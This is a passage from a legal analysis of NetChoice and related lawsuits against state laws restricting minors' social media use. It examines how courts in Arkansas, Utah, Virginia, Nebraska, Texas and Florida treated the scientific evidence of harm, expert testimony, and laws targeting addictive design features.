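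A failure of proof is different from a failure of tailoring. In the example of the imagined curfew for under-16s, a judge who finds a failure of proof concludes that the state's ten surveys don't show that late scrolling does harm. A judge who finds a failure of tailoring accepts that it does, but asks why the curfew stops a 15-year-old from reading a neighborhood message board at midnight but not from playing an online game until 3 a.m., and why the state didn't first remind parents that they can switch off the router. Better studies could fix a failure of proof, but they rarely fix a failure of tailoring unless they show that the sites a law covers are worse than the ones it exempts. Usually the legislature has to rewrite the law.

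### Arkansas: harm accepted, law struck down

Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act of 2023 (Act 689) barred anyone under 18 from opening an account without a parent's consent. Companies had to hire an outside vendor to check account holders' ages, for example with an identity document or a face scan. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the act on August 31, 2023, a day before it was due to take effect, and made the injunction permanent in March 2025.

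Between the two rulings, Arkansas had time to gather evidence that Ohio and Virginia did not use or did not have. Discovery ran from October 2023 to June 2024, including an extension, and lawyers questioned witnesses from the companies under oath. When Arkansas argued that the case needed more discovery, Brooks refused because the state had not said what facts it hoped to find.

In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, Judge Brooks (2025) did not doubt that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors," which he called well supported by the record. He drew on the Surgeon General's advisory, including its "double the risk" figure and its statement that social media can both benefit and harm children. Although he relied throughout on *Brown*, he did not ask whether the figures showed cause or only correlation.

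One reason may be that Arkansas also alleged a harm that psychologists don't dispute. It cited an FBI alert about adults who pose as girls online and blackmail boys, mostly aged 14 to 17, over sexual images. Brooks's finding covers predators as well as depression, so he could make it without siding with either Haidt or Odgers.

Brooks then compared the act's coverage with evidence Arkansas had cited, the number of suspected cases of child sexual exploitation that each company reported in 2022 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The act covered Facebook and Instagram, which reported the most cases, but exempted the companies with the next four highest totals: Google, WhatsApp, Omegle and Snapchat. It also covered Nextdoor, a site for neighbors, which had reported one case. Brooks pointed out that these were totals, so a small site could still be riskier for each user.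 The state's expert testified at the 2023 hearing that predators commonly used some of the exempt services to reach children.

The evidence on mental health also fit the act poorly. Arkansas's lawyers argued that the risk rises with the hours a teenager spends on social media, but the act did not limit those hours once a parent had approved an account, or require companies to tell parents how to limit them. Brooks also noted that the act exempted YouTube, the most widely used platform among children, and any company with revenue under $100 million a year, however harmful its content.

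Brooks also took an objection from *Brown*. If social media is as dangerous as the state believes, it is strange to let a child use it because one parent consents. If it isn't, the state has no good reason to keep out children whose parents don't care enough to fill in the consent form. This objection applies to any parental consent law, and better evidence of harm would strengthen it.

But this objection is weaker if social media badly harms a few teenagers and does not harm most, which is consistent with the research. A parent may then know better than a legislature whether their child is vulnerable, and asking the parent is a sensible response to a risk that varies from child to child. Brooks answered that Arkansas had not shown that a parent who approves an account stays involved afterward.

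Brooks also thought the state had less restrictive options. Phones, routers, browsers and several of the platforms already have parental controls. The state's expert said many parents don't know about them or can't use them, and Brooks replied that the state could tell them. He also cited a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social media sites open to minors. If that law was too broad, he thought, a law barring minors from whole platforms was no better.

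Finally, Brooks held that the act was too vague for companies to know whether it applied to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*, his main example was Snapchat, which the state's lawyers said was exempt, while one of the act's sponsors and the state's own expert thought the act covered it.

A later preliminary injunction, from December 2025, concerns a different Arkansas law, Act 901, which bans designs that companies know can have harmful effects (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025).

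### Utah: "a clear, causal relationship"

Utah passed its Minor Protection in Social Media Act in March 2024, after NetChoice sued over an earlier version. The act required companies to identify minors with at least 95% accuracy and to give them the most private settings, which only a parent could loosen. Companies also had to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications on minors' accounts.

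In *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah blocked the act three weeks before it was due to take effect. Chief Judge Robert Shelby found that the act's definition of social media was content-based, so he applied strict scrutiny. He read *Brown* much as NetChoice does, to require causal evidence, and held that Utah had not shown "a clear, causal relationship" between minors' use of social media and poor mental health, though he acknowledged that the two "may very well" be associated.

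The only report in the Utah record was the Surgeon General's advisory, which Judge Shelby thought offered "a much more nuanced view" than the state did. He quoted its warning of harm, but also its statements that the effects depend on the child's strengths and circumstances and that nobody had yet done robust independent safety analyses.

Shelby described the advisory accurately, and more fairly than the state did. Murthy's office had treated the missing safety analyses as a reason to worry, but Shelby saw them as a gap in the state's evidence. He did not discuss the studies in the advisory that come closest to showing that social media causes harm, the one on Facebook's arrival at colleges and the trial that paid people to leave it. Both involved adults, so they might not have changed his mind.

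Utah also filed a declaration in which Jean Twenge described many more studies. Shelby gave it little weight because the state had not filed the studies, so he couldn't check their methods or results. As he read the declaration, most of the studies showed only correlation, and the evidence of cause was limited to certain groups, such as teenage girls, or certain problems, such as body image. He cited, for example, an experiment in which young people assigned to cut their social media use to an hour a day became more confident about their appearance.

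That part of the ruling is open to criticism because Shelby did not explain why good causal evidence of damage to girls' body image would fail to show an "actual problem." The most likely explanation is that Utah had claimed far more, including depression, anxiety, eating disorders, poor sleep and trouble with attention. Its lawyers never said clearly which interest the act served, so Shelby had to infer one from the act's preamble and the state's general arguments.

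Shelby also faulted Utah for offering no evidence that its legislature had considered any research before voting. He found this "telling" because courts look for such evidence even under intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *Turner*. Utah would have to justify the act at trial, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah placed the same burden on it at the preliminary stage.

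Shelby then assumed for the sake of argument that Utah had proved the harm, and still ruled against the state. The act let minors spend as long as they liked on social media, which made little sense if excessive use was the danger. The state had no evidence that making a teenager press "play" would cut the time spent watching. A teenager could still get a notification about a favorite team from ESPN but not an identical one from X. The act also covered Dreamwidth, a blogging site that doesn't use endless scrolling or push notifications. Utah's lawyers pointed out that only half of parents use any parental controls, and Shelby answered that low use doesn't show the controls are ineffective.

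Fortune (2024) reported that Governor Spencer Cox was disappointed but called it "a battle worth waging" because of the harm to children. Utah appealed. The appeals court heard argument in November 2025 and had not ruled by late June 2026.

### Virginia: the science goes unchallenged

Seventeen months after the Utah ruling, Judge Patricia Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted all of a record hardly larger than the one in Utah, mainly because nobody disputed it. NetChoice did not challenge the pediatrician's declaration, and it conceded that Virginia has an interest in protecting children. It probably had little to gain from disputing the facts when it could win on the wording of the law.

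The pediatrician, Melissa Nelson, vice chair of the state's Board of Health, wrote that infinite scrolling, notifications and likes draw children back, and that children are especially prone to addiction because the parts of their brains that respond to rewards are overactive. She wrote that too much exposure can change the parts that control impulses and emotions, and that it contributes significantly to high rates of anxiety, depression and self-harm. Her claims went further than the National Academies committee's conclusions two years earlier, but Giles repeated them as background fact. Giles relied on the state's brief for the contents of the Surgeon General's advisory. According to the brief, the Surgeon General had declared a public-health crisis and urged regulators to limit children's use. Shelby had quoted the advisory itself, including its reservations.

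Giles accepted the harm, but this didn't help Virginia because the judge also asked whether the one-hour limit was the least restrictive way to prevent it. The state's lawyers argued that the limit was only a default, which parents could change. They cited a footnote in *Brown* under which a state may require rock concert promoters to turn away minors whose parents have told the promoters not to admit them. Giles distinguished that rule, which enforces a decision parents have already made, from Virginia's limit, which the state imposed and left parents to overturn.

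Judge Giles thought parents could take phones away, as Virginia's schools do during the school day. The state replied that legislators had found that parents weren't using the controls they already had. Giles answered that the question was whether a milder alternative existed, not whether the law would work. That answer was too quick, because the Supreme Court's rule, which she quoted, requires a state to choose a milder alternative if it "would serve the Government's purpose," and a control that parents ignore may not. Giles also suggested that Virginia advertise the controls, but she cited only NetChoice's arguments, not evidence that a campaign would work. Still, Virginia had the burden of showing that the alternatives would fail.

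The evidence of addiction even hurt Virginia's case when Giles considered intermediate scrutiny. The state's law exempted online games, even though the World Health Organization, which she cited, recognizes gaming disorder as an illness. That exemption was hard to reconcile with the purpose of protecting children from addictive products.

Virginia appealed in March 2026. The appeals court refused a stay in August and was due to hear argument on the appeal in October.

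### Nebraska and Louisiana: cause accepted, and still not enough

In June 2026 a judge accepted outright that social media harms minors, in a case over Nebraska's Parental Rights in Social Media Act. The act required age checks, and a parent's consent before anyone under 18 could open an account. Its sponsor had relied on the advisory. The state's expert reviewed local and national studies and concluded that social media had increased depression, self-harm and eating disorders among adolescents. The review included studies in which people who deleted their accounts became less depressed and anxious.

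The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, in *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), required "empirical support" for the harm, following an earlier appeals decision on violent video games. Senior Judge John Gerrard found that Nebraska had this support, writing that the state's data supported its claim that social media use had caused a mental health crisis. Many of the researchers themselves reject that conclusion. He then blocked the consent and age-check rules four days before they were due to take effect.

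He drew his reason from the same report, in which the expert blamed personalized feeds, posts about suicide and eating disorders, and teenagers' cruel comments to one another. The act didn't single out any of these. It covered nearly every site where account holders can post for others to see, including Dreamwidth and Nextdoor, which don't use personalized feeds, and it exempted some sites with the features the state complained about. It also exempted sites devoted mainly to career development, which made it content-based, since a company could escape the act by changing its subject to jobs while keeping every addictive feature.

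Gerrard let one challenged part of the act take effect, a rule that companies must let parents read everything their child posts, sends or receives on the site. The rule lets parents decide whether to look, and he thought it fitted the harms of unmonitored use. Yet he had noted earlier in the opinion that the state's expert cited no scientific evidence about parental monitoring. He blocked the consent rule, which restricted more speech, even though the state had supported it with a full expert report. NetChoice had argued against the monitoring rule only briefly, so the ruling may not last.

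Nebraska's legislators modeled their act on laws in Louisiana and Tennessee. In December 2025, in *NetChoice v. Murrill*, a federal judge permanently barred Louisiana from enforcing its law against certain NetChoice members, and the state appealed the next month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska. In Tennessee, however, a judge refused a preliminary injunction in June 2025 because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm, which is not a finding that the law is constitutional.

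### Texas: a ruling about a federal statute

Texas's House Bill 18 required social media companies to keep users they know are minors from seeing posts that promote or glorify harms such as suicide, eating disorders, drug use and bullying. In August 2024, a trial judge blocked this filtering rule. Among his reasons were that it failed strict scrutiny and conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In February 2025, he also blocked the law's rules on advertising to minors and on age checks for sites with a lot of sexual material, in a separate suit by a student group, a high school student and others.

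The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided both appeals on July 24, 2026. Writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) kept the filtering rule blocked only because of Section 230. She reasoned that a duty to screen users' posts makes a company liable as the publisher of those posts, which Congress has forbidden. She did not address the First Amendment, so the court never considered whether the posts harm anyone.

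The students and their allies lost their injunction because the law regulates companies, not users, and they had not shown that it would probably lead a platform to remove their posts. One of them, who posts about living with bipolar disorder, feared losing a joke video that warns against drinking. Douglas thought it too speculative that companies would treat such posts as promoting drug use or self-harm. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition* had already settled the age-check question in Texas's favor. Texas can therefore enforce the advertising and age-check rules for now, though the plaintiffs may be able to improve their case in the trial court.

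Judge James Ho dissented in part and would have lifted the whole injunction. He argued that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that selects posts for a child's feed, because the company is then speaking for itself.

### Did the judges reject the science?

| State and law | Harm accepted? | Causal proof demanded? | What decided the case | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, parental consent | Yes, including harm from predators | No | Tailoring; vagueness | Permanent injunction, March 2025 |
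| Utah, age checks and design limits | No | Yes | Failure of proof; tailoring as a separate ground | Appeal argued November 2025; no ruling by late June 2026 |
| Virginia, one-hour limit | Yes, unchallenged | No | Tailoring | Stay refused August 2026 |
| Nebraska, parental consent | Yes, as a cause | Empirical support required, and found | Tailoring | Consent rule blocked June 2026; parental monitoring allowed |
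| Texas, content filtering | Not considered on appeal | No | Section 230 | Filtering injunction upheld July 2026 |

Only the Utah ruling could be called a rejection of the science, and even there Judge Shelby was rejecting one state's limited evidence. He had one report and a declaration describing studies he couldn't read because they weren't attached, and nothing showed that legislators had looked at either document. Another state that submitted the studies themselves might have persuaded him.

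The other judges, Brooks, Giles and Gerrard, accepted the harm to minors but still ruled for NetChoice, so they didn't have to test the evidence as they would have if the outcome had depended on it. Giles heard no opposing account at all. It would therefore be just as wrong to say that these judges endorsed the science, and a state that quotes "can and does harm minors" as a court's verdict on the research is reading too much into the phrase.

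States could object that no legislature can meet the Utah ruling's demand for causal proof. Nobody can ethically assign children to years of heavy social media use to see whether they become depressed, and the companies hold much of the data that other methods would need. A state that must wait for proof may wait until today's children are adults, and the companies will benefit from a gap in the evidence that they helped create.

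This is a fair criticism of *Brown*, since the state bears the risk of uncertainty even when the other side is partly to blame for it. But it exaggerates what trial judges have required. Brooks and Giles didn't ask for causal proof, and Gerrard accepted Nebraska's evidence that social media had caused the harm, even though the research leaves experts divided. Any state could also fix several of the problems Shelby identified. Utah could have filed the studies, shown that its legislators had considered them and named the harm it meant to prevent.

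The harm a state alleges affects both the evidence it needs and how broad a law it can justify. A state that blames social media for a general mental health crisis can defend a law covering every platform and every minor, but it has to rely on disputed averages. If it alleges a more specific harm, such as the effect of appearance-focused videos on girls' confidence, it may have an experiment to cite but can't easily justify a law that also covers Nextdoor and boys who follow the news. Nebraska's lawyers made the broad claim, but their expert supported it with evidence about particular features. Gerrard's opinion depended on that mismatch. He wrote that if the legislature had wanted to focus on addictive features, "it could have done so."

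## Who were the expert witnesses, and how was their testimony tested?

Most of the states' experts were doctors and psychologists who described harm to children, while NetChoice relied mainly on its own staff and employees of its member companies. Nearly all of them testified in writing, and few had to answer the other side's questions. One exception was an age-verification expert whom Arkansas called to testify in court in 2023, and his answers helped NetChoice win.

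### Arkansas's live witness

Tony Allen, the technical editor of an international standard for age-checking systems, testified on August 15, 2023, seventeen days before Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act was due to take effect. According to *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, he told Judge Brooks that to check a user's age, an outside vendor could scan a digital driver's license in under a minute, tell the site only whether the user was an adult, and then delete the documents.

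Allen was less helpful to Arkansas on the act itself. He said the law would cover so few companies that "you can count them on your fingers." He thought the hardest part of a consent rule was confirming that the consenting adult is the child's parent, and the act did not explain how to do that. Brooks asked whether a parent's consent would keep a 17-year-old away from harmful material, and Allen said it would not.

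Allen also compared a site like Facebook to a shopping mall full of different stores. He said Britain's planned online safety law would require an age check at the door of a harmful store, while Arkansas would require one at the entrance to the mall. Brooks pointed out to the state's lawyer that a mall with a bar in it still lets children into the bookstore. The lawyer answered that "the whole mall is a bar." Brooks was not persuaded, and thought the British approach was closer to what the Supreme Court allows.

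Allen still supported some regulation. He favored rigorous age checks for harmful content and much wider use of parental controls. But lawyers choose which questions a written declaration answers, and Arkansas's lawyers would have had little reason to include these questions. Allen's written evidence could also hurt a state. He gave Utah a declaration the next year, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah doubted that the state needed its law, partly because Allen had written that "other methods exist" to protect children, including parental controls and web filters.

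Arkansas's medical witness was Karen Farst, a pediatrician who specializes in child abuse. In her affidavit, she described children who had been fooled online by adults posing as children their age. She wrote that children from abusive or troubled homes are especially vulnerable because they look online for the attachments they lack. NetChoice did not dispute that social media poses risks to minors, so nobody challenged her affidavit. Her account is firsthand and believable, but she can't tell from treating abused children how common the harm is among all children.

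### Twenge and Ferguson in Utah

Utah's mental health expert was Jean Twenge, whose declaration Judge Shelby largely discounted. He identified its weaknesses from the declaration itself, although another psychologist had already responded to it almost point by point.

Several Utah residents and a youth environmental group, represented by FIRE, had also sued over the same act. In July 2024 they filed a 30-page rebuttal by Christopher Ferguson, who took no fee. In *Declaration of Christopher Ferguson in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he first disputed the trends. Twenge had cited rising hospital admissions for self-injury, and Ferguson replied that hospitals had changed how they report such cases during the 2010s. He thought suicide counts were more reliable because "a body is a body." Suicides among American teenage girls rose in that decade, but so did suicides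 among adults aged 45 to 49, who adopt new technology less readily. Across Europe, where teenagers also have phones, youth suicide fell slightly. He concluded that American families were in distress and teenagers were suffering along with their parents.

Ferguson also disputed how Twenge described the studies. She had called the link between social media and depression in one meta-analysis "strong," but Ferguson calculated that it explained about 1.6% of the differences in depression among young people. She had also cited Facebook's internal finding that "we make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." He pointed out that more of the girls in that research had reported no effect or a good one, and that people often misjudge what causes their feelings. He accused her of leaving out experiments in which a break from social media did not help.

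These are good objections, and a lawyer could have put most of them to Twenge in an hour of cross-examination. Ferguson would also have had difficulty defending his own declaration. He criticized Twenge for inferring a cause from two trends that rose together, but then offered charts in which teenage girls' suicides rose along with births to unmarried mothers and with income inequality. He said both relationships held up under further statistical tests, but they are still correlations.

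He also dismissed the trial that paid adults to leave Facebook, because its effect was 0.09 standard deviations and he considers effects below 0.21 indistinguishable from noise. That cutoff comes from a paper he co-wrote on aggression, and it would also rule out the effect of Facebook's arrival on campuses. It is more persuasive for surveys, where almost all variables are slightly correlated, than for an experiment that assigns people at random. His other complaint, that participants could guess what the researchers hoped to find, does apply to experiments.

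Shelby denied the residents' motion without considering Ferguson's evidence, so he never had to choose between the two psychologists. He held that the residents lacked standing because the act regulates companies and nobody could say how the companies would treat minors without it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Court Enjoins the Utah "Minor Protection in Social Media Act"*, still thought Shelby had conceded too much to Twenge, since the evidence about girls and body image is "contestable."

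### Witnesses from the companies

NetChoice's declarations in Arkansas came from its general counsel, Carl Szabo, and from employees of Meta, Snapchat and Nextdoor. They mostly described what people do on the sites, the tools parents already have, and the cost of complying with the act. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, also cited surveys suggesting that social media reduces isolation and helps people find support when they are depressed. In Utah, Denise Paolucci of the blogging site Dreamwidth supplied facts that Judge Shelby used to show that the state's act covered too much.

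These witnesses know their products better than any outside expert, but they also have an interest in the outcome, and a state can't check most of what they say without access to company records. Some of their claims didn't need checking. Justyn Harriman, an engineering manager at Nextdoor, estimated that the Arkansas act would take his company at least six months to implement and raise costs "by up to 3000%." Arkansas disputed the burden, but NetChoice had standing to sue because compliance would cost its members something, whatever the amount. When the state later asked to investigate the costs, Brooks refused because the question no longer mattered.

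The companies' claims about safety tools mattered more because judges relied on these tools as a less restrictive alternative to the laws. Yet a list of tools doesn't show how many parents use them or whether they work. In March 2024, Judge Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas allowed limited discovery on this point in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin*. Arkansas wanted to know how often parents used each site's controls, how many sexual incidents the companies had recorded, and how many explicit posts they had removed. To show that such figures existed, the state cited Senate testimony by Arturo Bejar, a former Meta employee, about the company's systems for measuring harm to teenagers.

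This was the states' best early chance to test the industry's evidence, and it seems to have produced little. Brooks ruled for NetChoice a year later in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas. He cited the state's questioning of a Snapchat executive for a fact that helped the company, that Snapchat warns minors when they connect with someone who shares no friends with them.

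Florida also questioned company witnesses before the injunction ruling. In their *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), CCIA and NetChoice complained that Florida had demanded far-reaching discovery and then "barely cited any of that discovery" when it defended the law on the merits. By their account, the state argued instead that the groups had not proved the law covered their members, and after they produced evidence that it probably covered Snap, Florida used the evidence to sue Snap in state court. Focusing on standing made sense for a defendant, since a win on that issue would have ended the case without any dispute about children's mental health.

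### Looser rules for an early ruling

At a trial, a federal judge must screen expert testimony before jurors hear it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the opinion rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Judges relax these rules when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that courts usually make these decisions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. A judge may consider hearsay, and often admits a questionable declaration but gives it less weight.

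The 2023 Arkansas ruling shows that a judge can cite a figure without anyone having to explain its source. Along with Farst's affidavit, Brooks cited a fact sheet for families that put teenagers' average time online at almost nine hours a day, not counting homework. He ruled sixteen days after the hearing, which left little time to check where the figure came from.

The Tennessee Attorney General's *Appellee's Brief* relied on declarations by Allen, by a law enforcement officer, by a witness on the contracts that users accept, and by Kristopher Kaliebe, a psychiatrist. Kaliebe reported that emergency admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 had risen 281% since 2010. Ferguson had attacked the same kind of figure in Utah, but the Tennessee judge refused the injunction for lack of imminent harm, so he did not need to consider that objection. The state's lawyers also wrote that the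 Surgeon General had reported that social media "has catalyzed youth suicides." The Surgeon General's advisory was more cautious, linking childhood deaths "in certain tragic cases" to posts about suicide and self-harm and to dangerous online challenges.

States defending rules about design have called a different kind of expert. In the case over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, the state's witnesses included Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who studies how children use digital media, and Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who studies privacy. South Carolina relied on a declaration by Laura Edelson, another computer scientist, about features such as autoplay and filters that alter a user's appearance.

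Unlike in Arkansas and Virginia, NetChoice challenged that evidence. In its final brief before the ruling, filed in April 2026, NetChoice (2026) relied on a declarant named Weber to argue that Edelson's studies linked some features to longer viewing, regret and a fear of missing out, but did not show that the features caused these effects or the severe harms the act describes. It added that some of the research attributed harm to content, which South Carolina said it was not regulating. The exchange was more useful than the one in Utah because the two sides argued about the same features before the same judge.

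### Evidence from before and after the vote

Some of this evidence existed when legislators voted, and lawyers assembled the rest to defend the law. Tennessee's lawyers emphasize what legislators had before the vote, writing that the legislature held months of debates and hearings, considered the research and heard from NetChoice. Utah showed nothing comparable, and Shelby counted that against the state.

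Brooks was more forgiving. When NetChoice objected that discovery would reward Arkansas for passing an unconstitutional law, he replied that the state deserved "a full opportunity to defend the judgment of its legislature," and that the injunction protected everyone's speech in the meantime. The Supreme Court also looked at later evidence when it upheld the cable rules in the second *Turner* decision, considering first what Congress had known and then what the parties had gathered after the first appeal.

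Whether the date of the evidence should matter depends on what the judge is asking. A sound study is as useful after the vote as before it if the question is whether a harm is real, as *Brown* requires. But *Turner* asks whether legislators drew a reasonable inference, so what they had in front of them matters a great deal. Later evidence is least convincing as an explanation of a law's exemptions. Arkansas hoped that company records would show why its act covered Facebook but not Snapchat, though legislators had made that distinction without seeing the records. At the 2023 hearing, the state's lawyer had said they based it on the published counts of reported child exploitation. Brooks wrote in his ruling that the drafters apparently "did not read the article carefully."

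An expert hired after the vote also knows which conclusion the client needs. That justifies cross-examining the expert but not ignoring the testimony, because Twenge and Ferguson had each published their views long before lawyers contacted them.

### The injury trials

Experts on social media have faced much tougher questioning in suits by people who say the sites injured them. A Los Angeles judge coordinates the cases filed in California's state courts. A federal judge in California handles the pretrial stages of MDL 3047, a multidistrict litigation that combines similar suits from across the country with claims by school districts and states. In both proceedings, lawyers question the experts under oath before trial and can ask the judge to exclude them.

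The plaintiffs have to prove both general causation, that social media can cause an injury such as depression, and specific causation, that it did so in a particular plaintiff. The states' psychologists in the NetChoice cases addressed only general causation. In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed most of the plaintiffs' causation experts to testify in the California proceeding. Her decision meant that their methods were sound enough for jurors to consider, but jurors could still disbelieve the experts.

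The first of those trials ended in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman known in court as K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

The jury decided whether social media had harmed one plaintiff, which is a narrower question than whether a state law is justified, so the verdict does not prove that the state laws are. In the research's imaginary group of 1,000 students, social media badly hurts 85, helps 100 and leaves 815 unaffected. If one of the 85 sues, her medical records, her history on the site and her family's testimony may convince a jury that social media was more likely than not a substantial cause of her depression, even if it wasn't the only one. The company would then pay her, and the other 999 students would keep their accounts. A consent law or a time limit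 would restrict those students as well, and her case contains almost no evidence about the 915 whom social media did not hurt.

Conversely, if a jury finds that a plaintiff's depression came from trouble at home, social media may still have hurt the other 84.

Rulings from the injury cases need to be read with similar care. Tennessee's lawyers cite a 2024 decision in MDL 3047 to support their claim that the companies' safety tools miss harmful content and give parents false confidence. No jury had yet heard the evidence when the judge made that decision. He or she was deciding whether claims against Meta could go forward, and courts at that stage assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

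The testimony and company documents from these cases could be more useful to a state than the verdicts, because the companies have had a chance to contest them. States already quote the companies' own research. The State of Arkansas' *Defendants' Response in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed to defend a later social media law, quotes "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive," which the Wall Street Journal had published, in its first sentence, on teenagers who "want help controlling the time they spend on" social media. A company can't easily dismiss its own research as the work of a hired expert. But the quotation better supports a law that gives teenagers such controls than one that requires a parent's permission to open an account.

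## Is less proof needed when a law targets addictive design?

In principle, less proof is needed. If a law regulates how a site works and not what people say on it, a court may treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which gives legislators more room to act on uncertain evidence. In practice, this easier test has relaxed the required fit between the law and the harm more than the required proof of harm. It also doesn't guarantee that the state will win, since a trial judge and an appeals court both applied it to the same Florida law and disagreed.

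### Why states began to regulate features

By the summer of 2024, federal judges had blocked parental consent laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Mississippi. Those laws would have barred minors without a parent's consent from entire sites, including their lawful content. Legislators turned to the features they thought kept children online too long. A personalized feed selects posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts, so a reader never reaches the end of a page and stops there. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and push notifications prompt users to return after they have put the phone down.

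Autoplay works the same way whatever a video is about, so a rule against it looks content-neutral. States can compare such a rule to noise control. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City require performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The musicians objected that the sound mix is part of the music, but the Court upheld the rule because the city wanted to control the volume regardless of what was played.

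Claims about features are also easier to test than claims about social media in general. A company can switch off autoplay for a random half of its users and see whether they leave sooner. That experiment would show only whether autoplay lengthens use. A state that blames autoplay for depression must still show that the extra time does harm, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

A law that mentions autoplay can still be content-based. Utah's act mentioned it, but Judge Shelby applied strict scrutiny because of how the act defined social media.

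### Is choosing what to show a form of speech?

The companies mainly reply that a feed is their own expression, much as a front page is a newspaper's. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate users' posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a site engages in protected expression when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards. But the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online," and the dispute over design laws is largely about those feeds.

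One algorithm might demote videos that praise extreme dieting because the company thinks they are wrong. Another might measure how long a girl watches each video and show her more of whatever she watched longest, whether that is dieting or volleyball. *Moody* protects the choice to demote the dieting videos. The company's message is harder to identify in the second algorithm, since nobody there has decided that volleyball is worth watching. But a large platform's feed usually combines the two, removing what breaks the rules and then ranking the rest by predicted interest, so a court may need to know a good deal about how a feed works before it can decide whether the feed is speech.

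Challengers also argue that design can't be separated from content. If infinite scroll holds a teenager only because of what she finds there, a state's concern about the scrolling is really a concern about the speech. This is a good argument, but a state can reasonably reply that it is concerned about her being kept awake, whichever videos are responsible. That reply fails if the state's own experts blame particular posts, as Nebraska's expert did.

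The better a company proves that its feed is speech expressing its own judgment, the easier it also becomes to argue, as Judge Ho did in the Texas case, that Section 230 doesn't protect the feed.

### Florida: a ban that depends on design

Florida's HB 3, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in 2024, bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain sites and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It is stricter than the consent laws that judges had blocked, because parents cannot consent on behalf of a child under 14. It is a design law because of how it determines which sites are covered.

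HB 3 applies to sites that let people post or see what others post, use algorithms to select content for each user, and have at least one feature from a list that includes infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and visible counts of likes. The law covers such a site only if at least 10% of its users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day there, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

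Suppose 50,000 people under 16 use a site each day. If 4,900 of them average two hours or more, HB 3 doesn't apply. If another 100 reach that average, the site must close the account of every Florida child under 14, including those who use it for five minutes a day.

This definition avoids some mistakes that hurt other states. Florida's threshold would probably exclude Nextdoor and Dreamwidth without a list of exempt subjects that a judge could call content-based. But the threshold measures time rather than distress, so a boy who watches two hours of guitar lessons a day counts the same as one who can't stop watching videos he doesn't enjoy.

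The parties and their allies disagreed about what level of First Amendment scrutiny, if any, applied to HB 3. Florida's *Appellant's Initial Brief* (Uthmeier, DeSousa and colleagues, 2025) presented the law as consumer protection against addictive features and argued that it triggered no such scrutiny. Utah, 26 other states and the District of Columbia supported Florida, arguing in *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 26 Other States* (Purser, 2025) for intermediate scrutiny at most. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wanted strict scrutiny and called HB 3 "censorship dressed up as child protection."

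CCIA, which sued alongside NetChoice, made a related objection in *Florida's HB3 Violates the First Amendment By Singling Out Social Media Sites* (2026). HB 3 doesn't apply to a streaming service that autoplays cartoons for a 12-year-old all night if its viewers don't post anything. However, treating speakers differently leads to strict scrutiny only if challengers also show that the state favors some speakers because of what they say, as Judge Giles found in Virginia.

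### Three rulings on HB 3

According to NetChoice's timeline, the challengers sued in October 2024, and in March 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of standing. They filed an updated complaint two weeks later. On June 3, 2025, Judge Mark Walker granted a preliminary injunction.

Florida lost even though Walker applied intermediate scrutiny, the test that states hope courts will apply to design laws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*, he assumed that the state had a significant interest in keeping children away from addictive features, but called its restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" for doing so. He left in force a duty to delete a child's account when a parent asks. MediaPost quoted him as writing that young people are "not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents."

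"Blunt" is a fair word for the account ban, because Florida could have forbidden autoplay itself. Instead, it used autoplay to identify sites and then removed young children from them entirely, so a 13-year-old loses her school's announcements and her cousin's photographs as well as the autoplaying videos. A company could escape HB 3 and keep its youngest users by removing the listed features. That gives companies a reason to change their designs, though children have no control over whether they do.

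In November 2025 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to stay the injunction. Branch (2025), writing for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, called HB 3 "a targeted law" and thought it was probably content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, disagreeing that the law was content-neutral. In *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*, the law professor Clay Calvert (2026) saw the split as a sign of deeper disagreement about the First Amendment. The stay let Florida enforce the law during the appeal, and Attorney General James Uthmeier promised to do so, according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Tampa.

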